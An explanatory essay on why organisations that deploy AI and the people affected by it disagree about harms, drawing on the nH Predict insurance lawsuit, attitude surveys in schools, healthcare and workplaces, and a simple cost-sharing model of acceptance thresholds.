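# Why AI deployers and affected people disagree about harms, and whose judgment should count

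## Who deploys AI, who is affected, and what counts as harm

The organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the people those systems affect often disagree about the harms. School districts screen essays with AI, hospitals schedule patients with it, insurers review claims with it, and employers monitor staff with it. The managers who choose these systems often rate the harms lower than the students, patients and workers exposed to them do. The decision to use a system therefore depends heavily on whose estimate of the harm is counted. Managers can overlook losses that fall on other people, but the people affected can also fear a tool that would have helped them. Keeping a useful system out of a school or hospital also does harm, usually to people who never learn what they missed.

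### An insurer, its tool and its patients

One example is a lawsuit over an American insurer's software. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older people, and Medicare Advantage is the version that private insurers run under government contract. When a Medicare Advantage patient leaves hospital for a nursing facility, the insurer pays only for as long as the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation there, so somebody has to judge when that need ends. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a guide from the health policy research organisation KFF, calls such a check prior authorization if it happens before treatment and concurrent review if it happens during treatment.

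UnitedHealth Group, which owns a large insurer, gives this work to its subsidiary naviHealth. Staff there use a tool called nH Predict. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of past patients to project how long the patient will stay and what help they will need afterwards.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealth, paid for less than three weeks of rehabilitation. His family disagreed with the decision to stop and paid for his care themselves until he died, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026). His estate is now the lead plaintiff in a suit against the company. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth let nH Predict's projections override the patients' own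 doctors, and that managers disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from the projections. Patients then had to give up care or pay for it themselves.

In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company's lawyers describe nH Predict as a planning aid. They write that it helps care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, arrange home care or order safety devices before a patient leaves. They say that coordinators can approve cover but only physicians can refuse it, and that physicians apply Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool. They also say that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient's case. So even on the company's account, the tool's projection can affect when a patient's cover comes into question, though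 not how the physician rules.

Both sides dispute who made the decision because the rules depend on it. Medicare Advantage insurers may not judge medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the individual's circumstances, as KFF explains, and a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. The lawsuit is narrower, because a judge dismissed most of the claims as displaced by federal Medicare law. The remaining question is whether the insurer kept a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves this for later in the case, and the *Scheduling Order* (2026) shows that the court was still changing pre-trial deadlines in September. A jury could answer that question without deciding whether Lokken still needed the rehabilitation, which was his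 family's original disagreement with the insurer.

### Roles, and people who hold more than one

The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system, here naviHealth. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, here UnitedHealth's insurance business, working through naviHealth. Users operate the system or read its output, as the care coordinators do. Affected people, such as Lokken and the relatives who paid, are those whose treatment, schooling, work or prospects the system changes, whether or not they use it.

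The European Union's AI Act of 2024 draws similar lines but uses "provider" for developer. In the text that Digital Policy Alert reproduces, the term also covers a body that has a system built for it and puts it into service under its own name. A hospital that commissions its own triage software can therefore be both provider and deployer. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six main categories of actor in the Act's definitions and describes how an organisation can move from one to another. All six involve making, supplying or running AI systems, and none of them covers the patient.

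A person can also belong to more than one of these groups. A care coordinator works for the deployer and uses its tool. If the plaintiffs are right about the discipline, her job also depends on staying close to the tool's projections, so she is affected by it too. The company says that her own clinical judgment governs the review schedule. A teacher whose district buys an essay checker is in a similar position. She reads the flags and then has to accuse a student she will keep teaching for the rest of the school year.

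Affected people don't all want the same thing, either. Suppose one patient's family learns from nH Predict's projection that he will need a handrail and a home aide, and arranges both before he comes home. Another patient recovers more slowly than projected, so the insurer reviews her coverage too early. Generous review can also hurt whoever pays the claims. Emerson (2026), in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*, reports that several big companies accuse the same insurer of improperly approving claims in health plans the companies fund themselves.

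It is sometimes hard to say who the deployer is. In January 2026 traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, began to require advance approval for more than a dozen procedures in six states, under a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). A federal agency set up the pilot, and private technology companies carry out the reviews with tools that may include AI, though a human clinician must review every denial. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the arrangement in effect gives the companies decision-making authority. Because the agency chose the programme and the companies run the systems, a patient could reasonably complain to either.

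### Harm, risk and the paperwork

A harm is a setback to something a person has reason to value, such as health, income, learning, privacy, dignity or the chance to appeal. It is not enough that the person values it. A student who passes off a chatbot's essay as her own loses something she values when a detector catches her, but most people would say she had no good claim to it. An insurer might argue the same about a patient who wants to stay in a nursing facility after the medical need has passed. His family would answer that he still needs the care, so the two sides would be disagreeing about the facts of his condition.

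Risk is the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, which is also how the AI Act defines it in the European Commission's *Article 3*. When severity has a unit, we can multiply it by the probability to get an expected loss. A one-in-ten chance of losing ten hours is an expected loss of one hour, and so is a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a thousand hours. But few people would treat those two as the same risk, and many harms have no unit.

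Risk perception is a person's or group's judgment of how likely, severe and acceptable a harm is. Deployers have risk perceptions too, although the term can suggest that they know the risk and everyone else only perceives it. A hospital's estimate of how often its software will fail, for example, is a risk perception that may rest on better or worse data than a patient's.

Organisations record such judgments in several ways. An impact assessment is a documented study, usually made before deployment, of whom a system may harm and how. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The deployer often decides alone to whom the system must be acceptable. UnitedHealth, for instance, has an internal AI Review Board, and the plaintiffs needed a court order to get its documents on nH Predict.

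### Four disagreements that look alike

When a deployer calls a system safe and the people exposed to it call it dangerous, they may disagree about how likely a harm is, how severe it is, whether it counts as a harm, or whether it is worth accepting. Someone at a school board meeting could express any of these disagreements by saying "this thing isn't safe".

Deployers and affected people may disagree first about how probable a harm is. Suppose a school district uses software to flag essays written with AI, and the software wrongly flags one honest essay in a hundred, a false positive rate of one percent. The district considers that rate small. But a student who hands in twenty honest essays a year has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, chance of at least one false flag if the errors fall at random, which they may well not. If the software more often misjudges the plain prose of students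 who are still learning English, a few students will receive most of the false flags, and the rest will see little cause for concern. The district can check for this by running the software on essays that students wrote under supervision and breaking down the errors by student. The Lokken plaintiffs' estimate of nH Predict's error rate has a similar weakness, because they infer it from the share of denials overturned on appeal, and patients who appeal may have stronger cases than patients who don't.

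Deployers and affected people can agree on how often a harm occurs and still disagree about how severe it is. Some hospitals use software to predict which patients will miss an appointment, so that the scheduling office can book a second patient into the same slot. Suppose the hospital and its patients agree on how often both people turn up. The scheduling office sees a forty-minute wait, but a patient who is paid by the hour and has to collect a child at three may leave without seeing the doctor, then wait a month for another slot. To find out how severe the harm is, the hospital would have to track what happens to patients after they leave, which waiting times don't show.

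In a workplace, the two sides may disagree about whether there is any harm to measure. Suppose a call centre uses software to score its agents' tone of voice on every call. Managers point out that nobody has lost pay or a job over a score. The agents accept this but still object to eight hours a day of automated listening as a loss of privacy and dignity. Evidence that the scores are accurate would not address this objection.

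The Medicare pilot raises the same problem outside the workplace. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who for several years has driven two and a half hours each quarter to get a spinal injection for back pain. On one such trip in February, he learned that he now needed approval first. He returned about a month later and got the injection, after ten hours on the road in all. He was not harmed if harm means losing necessary treatment for good. If it means a setback to anything a person has reason to value, the extra journey counts, and a month's wait with a bad back surely does. How one reads the programme's records depends partly on which definition one uses. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), written for the digital-rights group that sued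 to obtain the records, finds widespread delays and denials in them, along with reports of patient harm. Hanson, who reviewed letters from a later release, concludes that they do not establish that patients lost medically necessary care. Both can be right, because a delay is a harm under the broader definition but only an inconvenience under the narrower one.

The remaining disagreement is over whether a harm is worth accepting, and it can remain even when the parties agree on everything else. Suppose a school district is considering software that scans messages on school laptops for signs that a student may hurt himself. Everyone agrees that it will bring help to a few students in danger. They also agree that each year, for about one student in two hundred, an adult will read a private message for no good reason, and on how bad that is. The administrators would accept a probability of up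 to one in a hundred, while the student council would accept at most one in a thousand. These are their acceptance thresholds, the highest probability of harm at which each party would still accept the deployment. One in two hundred lies between them, so the administrators say yes and the council says no.

A more precise estimate of the error rate will not resolve the disagreement between the administrators and the council, but changing the terms might. For example, a counsellor, rather than the principal, could read the messages and delete the harmless ones the same day. The council also does not speak for every student. A student who has lost a friend to suicide might set the threshold far higher than the administrators do, and she is as much an affected person as the student whose joke a counsellor reads.

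### Why "experts" and "the public" are rough stand-ins

Researchers comparing the views of deployers and affected people often have to rely on surveys of "experts" and "the public", but neither label fits well. The experts are typically people who research or build AI, which makes them closer to developers than to deployers. The person who signs the contract for an AI system is more likely to be a hospital executive or a district's head of technology, who may know much less about AI than these experts but much more about the budget.

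The public corresponds even less closely to the people affected. It includes people these systems have never touched, people they have helped, and managers who buy them. KFF notes that some patients now use AI to write appeals against insurers' refusals. The people with the most at stake are hard to reach. A survey of adults excludes schoolchildren, and a frail patient in a nursing facility is unlikely to fill in an online questionnaire. A small group with heavy exposure also barely changes an average over the whole population.

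Experts also tend to differ from the public in education and income, which could affect their answers regardless of what they know about AI. The wording of the question matters a lot too. Asked about "AI", an engineer may picture a system she has tested while a retired bus driver pictures something from the news, so their answers could differ even if they would judge the same tool the same way. A better comparison would put one question about one tool to the people who chose it and the people subject to it. For nH Predict, for example, naviHealth's physicians could be asked how often cover ends before the patient is ready to go home, and their answers could be compared with those of patients and their families.

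## How far apart the two sides are in schools, healthcare and workplaces

The large surveys of attitudes to AI mostly cover the technology in general rather than particular tools, and many include only one side. In a few, a group close to the deployers and a group close to the affected people answered the same questions, and these surveys give the best measure of the gap. Executives, district leaders and AI experts are usually more optimistic than everyone else, sometimes by 50 percentage points or more. But the two sides agree on some questions, and on a few the executives or experts are more worried.

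### AI experts and the American public

Surveys by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, provide a useful baseline (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts, who were authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences, between August and October of that year. 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be very or somewhat positive, while 15% of the experts and 35% of the public expected a negative effect. The rest chose "equally positive and negative" or were unsure.

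The gap was even wider on how AI would affect people personally. Among the experts, 76% said it was more likely to benefit than to harm them, compared with 24% of the public. Both groups could be right, since an engineer who builds AI systems may well gain more from them than a cashier does.

On narrower questions the gap ranged from enormous to nothing. In the table, "highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

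| Share who | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| expect a positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| expect a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| expect a positive effect on school education | 61% | 24% |
| expect a positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% |
| are highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
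| are highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| are highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| are highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

The experts were more pessimistic than the public about some occupations. Among the experts, 62% expected AI to leave fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, and 38% expected fewer jobs for lawyers, compared with 23% of the public.

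A small part of the gap between experts and the public comes from gender, because most of the experts were men, and men were more optimistic than women in both groups. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure of 56% implies that roughly three in four of the experts who answered were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the experts' figure would have been about 50%, and the gap with the public would have shrunk from 39 points to about 33. The sample may also differ from AI experts as a whole in other ways, because nobody knows the make-up of that population and Pew could not weight the answers to match it.

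The experts' employers made a bigger difference when Pew asked how much confidence people had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among university experts, 60% had little or none, as did 59% of the public, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. Academic experts know at least as much about AI as the average adult, so knowledge of the technology can't explain why company experts are more trusting. Perhaps company experts see good practice that outsiders miss, or perhaps people who trust companies are more willing to work for them.

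Two surveys from 2026 update the public's side, though neither included experts. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, while 9% were more excited than concerned. The figures were nearly the same in August 2024, at 51% and 11%. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 16% expected a positive effect.

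The share of adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half, but the public's worry about AI has not eased, which suggests that it doesn't come mostly from unfamiliarity. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do, and they were also more likely to expect it to harm them.

Gottfried and colleagues also asked adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction. Answers to questions about "AI" therefore probably reflect people's views of ChatGPT more than their views of software that reviews insurance claims or ranks job applicants, which many of them have never knowingly encountered.

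### Corporate leaders, and the effect of wording

Corporate leaders are a better stand-in for deployers than conference speakers. *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) compares the views of 105 corporate leaders, 102 investors and 1,000 American adults, all surveyed in April 2026 for Just Capital, a non-profit that polls the public about corporate conduct. Ninety percent of the leaders expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years, compared with 76% of the investors and 70% of the public.

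The gap between leaders and the public is now only 20 points. In autumn 2025 it was 35 points, with leaders at 93% and the public at 58%, according to Just Capital's *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025). The gap narrowed almost entirely because the public grew more optimistic.

This is hard to reconcile with Pew's surveys, in which the public was consistently pessimistic and only 16% expected a positive effect on society. The choice of answers explains only part of the difference. Pew let people say "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", and about four in ten did. Leaving those people out, 16% positive against 40% negative becomes 29% positive, still far below 70%. The extra answers also don't explain the size of Pew's gap between experts and the public. Leaving them out of the 2024 comparison gives 79% positive among experts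 and 33% among the public, which widens the gap from 39 points to 46.

Something else must explain the difference between the surveys. Just Capital asked about the next five years and Pew about the next 20, and a person might look forward to better software by 2031 but dread what comes after. The samples also differ. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, whereas the polling firm Harris questioned the public online for Just Capital and matched the sample to population benchmarks. Neither series has asked one sample both questions, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes. Two groups should therefore be compared only within one survey. Setting the 90% of corporate leaders from Just Capital beside the 16% of the public from Pew would produce a gap of 74 points, most of it an artefact of the differences between the surveys.

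The leaders' figures are also imprecise. Even a random sample of 105 has a margin of error of almost ten points when opinion is evenly split, and these leaders came from a company that supplies clients with expert consultants. The investors' figures are even less reliable. In the first round, the investors were people who had registered for a charity's investment conference, and by the third, a different firm was recruiting them. Their optimism rose from 80% to 94% and then fell to 76%, and some of that change may reflect who answered.

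Business respondents were more worried than the public about some harms. In the April survey, 47% of corporate leaders and 57% of investors expected AI to damage the environment, compared with 35% of the public. Similarly, 82% of investors expected AI to raise unemployment, compared with about 58% of the public. But when Just Capital asked for the most likely effect on jobs over the next two or three years, 30% of the public chose large-scale losses, compared with 22% of leaders. Leaders more often expected a drop in entry-level positions, which is still a serious harm to anyone about to leave college.

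### Schools

In schools, the survey evidence comes closer to comparing the people who deploy AI with those it affects. RAND, an American research organisation, surveys standing panels of district leaders, principals, teachers, parents and students. In 2025 its researchers Doss, Bozick and colleagues asked several of these groups whether greater use of AI would harm students' critical thinking. eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026) reports that 61% of parents, 55% of high school students and 48% of middle school students thought it could, compared with only 22% of district leaders.

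These figures are the most direct evidence from schools that deployers rate a harm lower than affected people do, because district leaders run the organisations that buy the software and students are the people whose thinking may be harmed. The 39-point gap between parents and district leaders happens to equal the gap between AI experts and the public over AI's effect on the country.

But the survey question covered AI use in general, so the answers are not evidence about software that districts deploy. Much of students' AI use is with chatbots they found themselves. In a later RAND survey, 61% of high school students said they used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which were far more popular than tutoring tools. If a superintendent is thinking of the reading tutor her district licensed, and a father is thinking of his son pasting history questions into ChatGPT, they could give opposite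 answers and still agree about both products.

The later survey, published by RAND as *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), covered only students. The news site MeriTalk gives its sample as 1,214 people aged 12 to 29 in December 2025. *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026) reports that the share of middle school students worried about their critical thinking rose from 48% in February to 68%, and the share of high school students from 55% to 65%. These figures don't show that the gap between students and district leaders has grown, because the leaders' 22% comes from the earlier round and their worry may have risen just as fast.

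Students also used AI more as they worried more about it. Between May and December 2025, the share using it for homework rose from 30% to 46% in middle school and from 49% to 60% in high school. Students may have become more worried because they noticed the tools' effects on them, or because they had spent the year hearing adults warn about AI. The survey can't separate these explanations, and Schwartz cautioned that "just thinking it harms your critical thinking isn't proof". Trials that measure learning directly are a better test of who is right.

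Reports of the RAND surveys describe the question slightly differently. In the account of the first round, respondents believed that AI "could" harm critical thinking, while in Prothero's account of the second, students were concerned that it was eroding their own. A cautious district leader might accept that AI could do harm but reject the claim that it is doing so now, so anyone repeating the comparison should use the same words each time.

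Students also disagree among themselves. In the December survey, 75% of female students and 59% of male students said AI harmed critical thinking, although both groups used AI equally often, according to eSchool News (2026). That 16-point gap is larger than the gap between middle and high school students in either round. The Gates Foundation, which supports work on education, helped pay for the survey.

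Teachers appear to be closer to parents than to their own district leaders. In surveys by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights advocacy group, 70% of teachers worried that AI weakens critical thinking and research skills (Education Week, 2025). The group surveyed nationally representative samples of teachers and parents of students in grades 6 to 12, and of students in grades 9 to 12, between June and August 2025. However, it asked about worry while RAND asked about belief, and a teacher can worry about something she thinks is unlikely. The 70% and the 22% therefore suggest a split within the deployer's own staff but don't measure it.

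*Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), from another advocacy group, Common Sense Media, goes further in its headline than a survey of teenagers can establish. Teenagers can report how they use a chatbot, but they may misjudge, in either direction, whether using it has weakened their reasoning.

Students also fear being falsely accused of cheating, a harm that schools can cause directly by checking essays for AI. Half of the students in RAND's first round worried about this. By December, 64% of high school students did, and they were also more likely than middle school students to say that their teachers check for AI use.

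Students and teachers may mean different things by a "false" accusation. *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*, an account of the December survey from California's association of school boards (CSBA), reports that 72% of the students said using AI to brainstorm ideas isn't cheating. A student who brainstorms with a chatbot and is then flagged by a detector will feel wrongly accused, while her teacher may think the software worked perfectly. A written rule would settle which of them is right, but only about a third of middle and high school students said their school had one for homework.

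In RAND's first round, district leaders and students also gave different accounts of AI training. In spring 2025, 35% of district leaders said their schools trained students to use AI, while more than 80% of students said no teacher had explicitly taught them how to use it for schoolwork. Both could be accurate, because a district's training may reach only a few classrooms. But a district leader who counts the training as a safeguard will rate the risk lower than a student who never received it.

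### Healthcare

Of the ten areas that McClain and colleagues asked about, the public was most hopeful about medical care, where 44% expected AI to have a positive effect. Among the experts, 84% expected this, a gap of 40 points.

The gap between experts and the public varies a lot with gender. Among the public, 54% of men but only 34% of women expected AI to improve medical care, compared with 89% of men and 72% of women among experts. Male experts and women in the general public were 55 points apart, while female experts and men in the general public were only 18 points apart. A hospital that consults a few enthusiastic male patients could wrongly conclude that its patients in general agree with its engineers.

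People can also expect AI to improve medicine over 20 years and still distrust it today. Only 26% of the public thought AI would currently do better at medical diagnosis than the people whose job it is, though this was the highest figure for any task on the list, well above the 10% for parole decisions. Some patients have started to consult AI on their own, and adults reported using chatbots for medical advice to Gottfried and colleagues in 2026.

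None of this measures how far hospital managers and patients disagree, because Pew didn't survey either group separately. People could also easily take the question to be about cures and better scans. A woman might be glad that software checks her mammogram for tumours but appalled that an insurer uses software to project when her mother should leave a nursing facility. She would count among the 44%, but her answer wouldn't show support for a tool like nH Predict.

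Clinicians complicate the comparison further, because their interests sometimes match the hospital's and sometimes the patient's. A physician may want software that writes up her notes, which also saves her employer money. If the same hospital bought software that pressed her to discharge people sooner, she might well side with her patients. A survey question about whether nurses and physicians trust "AI in healthcare" would average these two reactions. To separate them, the question would have to specify the tool and who acts on its output.

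### Workplaces

Charter, a company that studies work, asked executives and employees the same question in a single survey of 5,002 full-time American desk workers who use AI in their jobs. Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, reports that 85% of the executives and 56% of the employees were at least somewhat optimistic about AI's effect on their organisation. The two groups were 29 points apart, but most employees were still optimistic.

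However, the question was about the organisation, and an employee might think that AI will be excellent for her company and terrible for her. Charter also left out people who don't use AI at work, who tend to be less hopeful. In August, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 35% of daily AI users were more optimistic about its effect on the job market and 33% were more pessimistic. Among people who never use it, 5% were more optimistic and 31% more pessimistic. Pessimism doesn't fall steadily with use, though, because the most pessimistic group was people who use AI once a month or less, with 7% optimistic and 52% pessimistic. Including non-users, and workers without desk jobs such as warehouse and care workers, would probably widen Charter's gap.

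In Charter's research, about a third of managers and executives trusted AI over their own judgment on work decisions, compared with 16.3% of employees who manage nobody. Executives were more likely than workers to say they check AI's output (81% to 71%), but they were also 3.3 times as likely to use output they doubted. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, attributed this to executives being less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. If so, an executive and an employee could agree on how often the tool is wrong and still disagree about whether to rely on it.

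Just Capital found an even wider gap over job satisfaction. Among corporate leaders, 84% said AI had improved it, compared with only 43% of employees who use AI. Just Capital's text suggests that the leaders were describing their own satisfaction, so the two groups may not disagree, and leaders may just have had better experiences. They would disagree if leaders assumed that their staff felt the same way. Only 25% of leaders whose companies had looked at employee satisfaction reported measurable gains in it, down from 37% in the previous round, so some leaders have seen evidence that it isn't improving.

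Executives can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate workers' hostility to AI. According to Gartner (2025), executives often blame workers' resistance when AI fails to deliver value, yet 65% of employees said they were excited about using AI at work. Gartner sells businesses research and advice on making such projects succeed, so the finding suits its business. The finding is also about AI that employees use themselves, and a call-centre agent who is excited about software that drafts her emails may still hate software that scores her voice.

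The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about algorithmic management. This is software that fully or partly automates managers' tasks, such as allocating shifts, tracking work speed or setting targets. Not all of it uses AI. The managers generally liked the software, and 60% said it had improved the quality of their decisions.

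Even so, nearly two-thirds of the managers who used such tools had noticed at least one problem with them in their own workplace. It was unclear to 28% who would be accountable for a wrong decision, 27% couldn't follow the software's logic, and 27% thought it didn't adequately protect workers' physical and mental health. Complaints were most common in the United States, where firms use the tools most heavily. American managers commonly believed the tools reduced bias in decisions, while managers in Europe and Japan more often saw no effect or an increase.

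The OECD surveyed only managers, so its figures can't show a gap between them and workers. They do show that managers can share much of the worry that outsiders attribute to workers. A mid-level manager often didn't choose the software, has to defend its decisions to her team, and may have her own targets set by it. The executive who bought it might have answered quite differently.

Surveys of workers alone don't supply the missing half, because they cover other things. For example, *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (CEC European Managers, a confederation of managers' organisations, 2026) describes a survey by two European Union agencies, Eurofound and the European Labour Authority. In that survey, 75% of the participating workers were subject to constant time tracking, and two-thirds had their communications and screens monitored. Those figures measure how many workers were monitored, not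 what they thought of it. Some may resent the tracking, and others may be glad of an accurate record of their overtime.

For *AI at Work* (2026), the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,533 Americans in the workforce in June 2026. Two-thirds expected AI to make work worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on workers, rather than better by taking over repetitive tasks and helping with harder ones. Each option combined several predictions, so someone who expected fewer jobs but more interesting ones would have struggled to choose. The result is therefore a better guide to workers' general mood than to any particular harm they foresee.

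The same survey found that workers were sharply divided by education and income over how AI would affect their own jobs. Among those with a college degree, 46% said AI would help them and improve their job, compared with only 19% of those with a high school education. One in ten workers earning less than $50,000 expected AI to replace their job, twice the share among high earners. On AI, a well-paid analyst may therefore have more in common with her chief executive than with the person who cleans her office, although a survey of "employees" would group her with the cleaner.

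Earlier OECD surveys found workers much happier than the Groundwork survey did. Both workers and employers were generally very positive about AI's effect on performance and working conditions, although they also worried about job losses. Many workers trusted their employers to introduce it well. Results were better for workers whose employers had trained or consulted them, though employers who consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways. These findings are compatible with the Groundwork survey, because a worker can find that AI has made her present job easier and still expect it to leave fewer jobs for other people.

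Employees are more optimistic than executives about how AI will affect jobs at their own firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and Bloom, 2026) reports that executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. The executives came from several countries but the roughly 3,000 employees were all American, so it is fairer to compare them with American executives, who predicted a cut of 1.2%, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. For a firm with 1,000 staff, that means 12 fewer jobs in the executives' forecast and 5 more in the employees'.

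Employees may not know what their employers are planning. They may also be right about their own jobs, because executives across the countries expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. Most of the harm would then fall on applicants who never get an offer, and a survey of a firm's executives and employees does not include them.

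## Who gains from a deployment and who bears its losses

When a company uses AI so that it can hire fewer people, it saves on wages, and the applicants it would have hired lose that income. The company and the applicants could agree on exactly how many jobs will be lost and still disagree about using the AI, because the company gains from it at the applicants' expense.

### A two-party model

Suppose an insurer uses software to review claims, and nobody disputes the following figures, which are invented for this example. The software saves the insurer $40 a case in staff time. In one in 200 cases, it leads the insurer to stop a patient's care too early, causing a $10,000 loss from bills and slower recovery. The insurer bears a tenth of that loss through appeals and settlements, and the patient bears the rest.

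On each case, the insurer gains $40 and loses an average of 0.005 × $1,000 = $5, for a net gain of $35. Patients gain nothing and lose an average of 0.005 × $9,000 = $45. Together, they are $10 worse off per case. Over 100,000 cases, the insurer makes $3.5 million, and 500 patients lose $9,000 each.

The same figures give each side's acceptance threshold. If a party gains *b* dollars a case and would bear *ℓ* dollars of the loss when harm occurs, its expected result is *b* − *pℓ*, where *p* is the probability of harm. The party breaks even when *p* = *b*/*ℓ* and loses on average at any higher probability. The insurer's threshold is 40/1,000, or 4%. For both sides together it is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. For patients, who share none of the saving, it is zero. The insurer would accept a probability of harm ten times as high as the two sides together should, because it bears only a tenth of the loss.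 Better data on the error rate wouldn't change its decision unless they showed a rate above 4%.

Changing who pays for the harm, or who gets the saving, moves the thresholds:

| Arrangement | Insurer accepts up to | Patients accept up to |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer keeps the $40 and bears a tenth of the loss | 4% | 0% |
| Insurer keeps the $40 and bears half the loss | 0.8% | 0% |
| Insurer keeps the $40 and bears the whole loss | 0.4% | any rate, if compensation is complete |
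| Insurer bears a tenth of the loss and gives patients half the saving | 2% | 0.22% |
| Insurer bears a tenth of the loss and gives patients nine-tenths of the saving | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Liability changes the insurer's decision only if the insurer bears enough of the loss. At an error rate of 0.5%, it would go ahead unless it bore more than 80%. Injured patients also have to claim what they are owed. If the law makes the insurer pay in full but only one injured patient in ten makes a claim, the insurer still expects to pay $1,000 per injury, and its error-rate threshold goes back to 4%.

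Sharing the saving brings the two sides into agreement when each gets the same share of the gain as it bears of the loss, as in the last row. At 0.5%, no split of the $40 saving can satisfy both sides, because patients alone would need $45. At 0.2%, the tool would save $40 a case and do $20 of harm, $18 of it to patients. Patients would still object if they got none of the saving, but any payment to them between $18 and $38 would leave both sides better off than not using the tool.

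In the model, a dollar is worth the same to everyone, which favours the insurer. An insurer can spread its losses over thousands of cases, but a family with $5,000 in the bank cannot. The model doesn't settle the ethical question of whether it is right to impose a loss on one person for another's gain. Real patients may also benefit from the tool. If it approved most claims a day sooner and patients valued that at $10 a case, their threshold would rise from zero to about 0.11%.

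An uneven split of gains and losses can also prevent the deployment of systems that people would want. Suppose scheduling software would cost a hospital $30 per patient and save each patient waiting time worth $100. If the hospital gets none of that $100, it has no financial reason to buy the software.

### Exposure and responsibility

A survey of AI specialists supports part of this account. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, from privacy loss to cyberattacks, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they scored seven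 kinds of actor from 1 to 5 on vulnerability and on responsibility for dealing with the risk.

AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as consumers and employees subject to AI decisions, had median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Affected stakeholders scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks. Developers of general-purpose AI scored highest for responsibility, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies.

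The people most exposed were not the most responsible for acting. Neither were deployers, though the panel gave them moderate to high responsibility for many risks. The study is therefore better evidence about the companies that build large AI models than about deployers such as insurers or school districts. It also didn't cover who profits. Its responsibility score combined an actor's duty to act, ability to act and part in causing the harm, so a high score might mean only that the actor could fix the problem.

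It is also normal for the people most exposed to a harm not to be the ones responsible for preventing it. Saeri and colleagues point out that airline passengers are the most vulnerable to a crash, while engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing one. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability make that arrangement tolerable in aviation, but Saeri and colleagues think the equivalents for AI are new or missing.

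The panel consisted of risk specialists, some of whom had nominated themselves, so its members may have been more worried than AI experts in general. The panel was 68% male, and 79% of its members came from Europe or North America. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the analysis.

### Algorithms in insurers' coverage decisions

The evidence from American health insurers is much more direct. The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer keeps what it doesn't spend on care. The sums are far larger than $40 a case. In 2023, an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare $16,000, and one in a long-term care hospital cost $43,000, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

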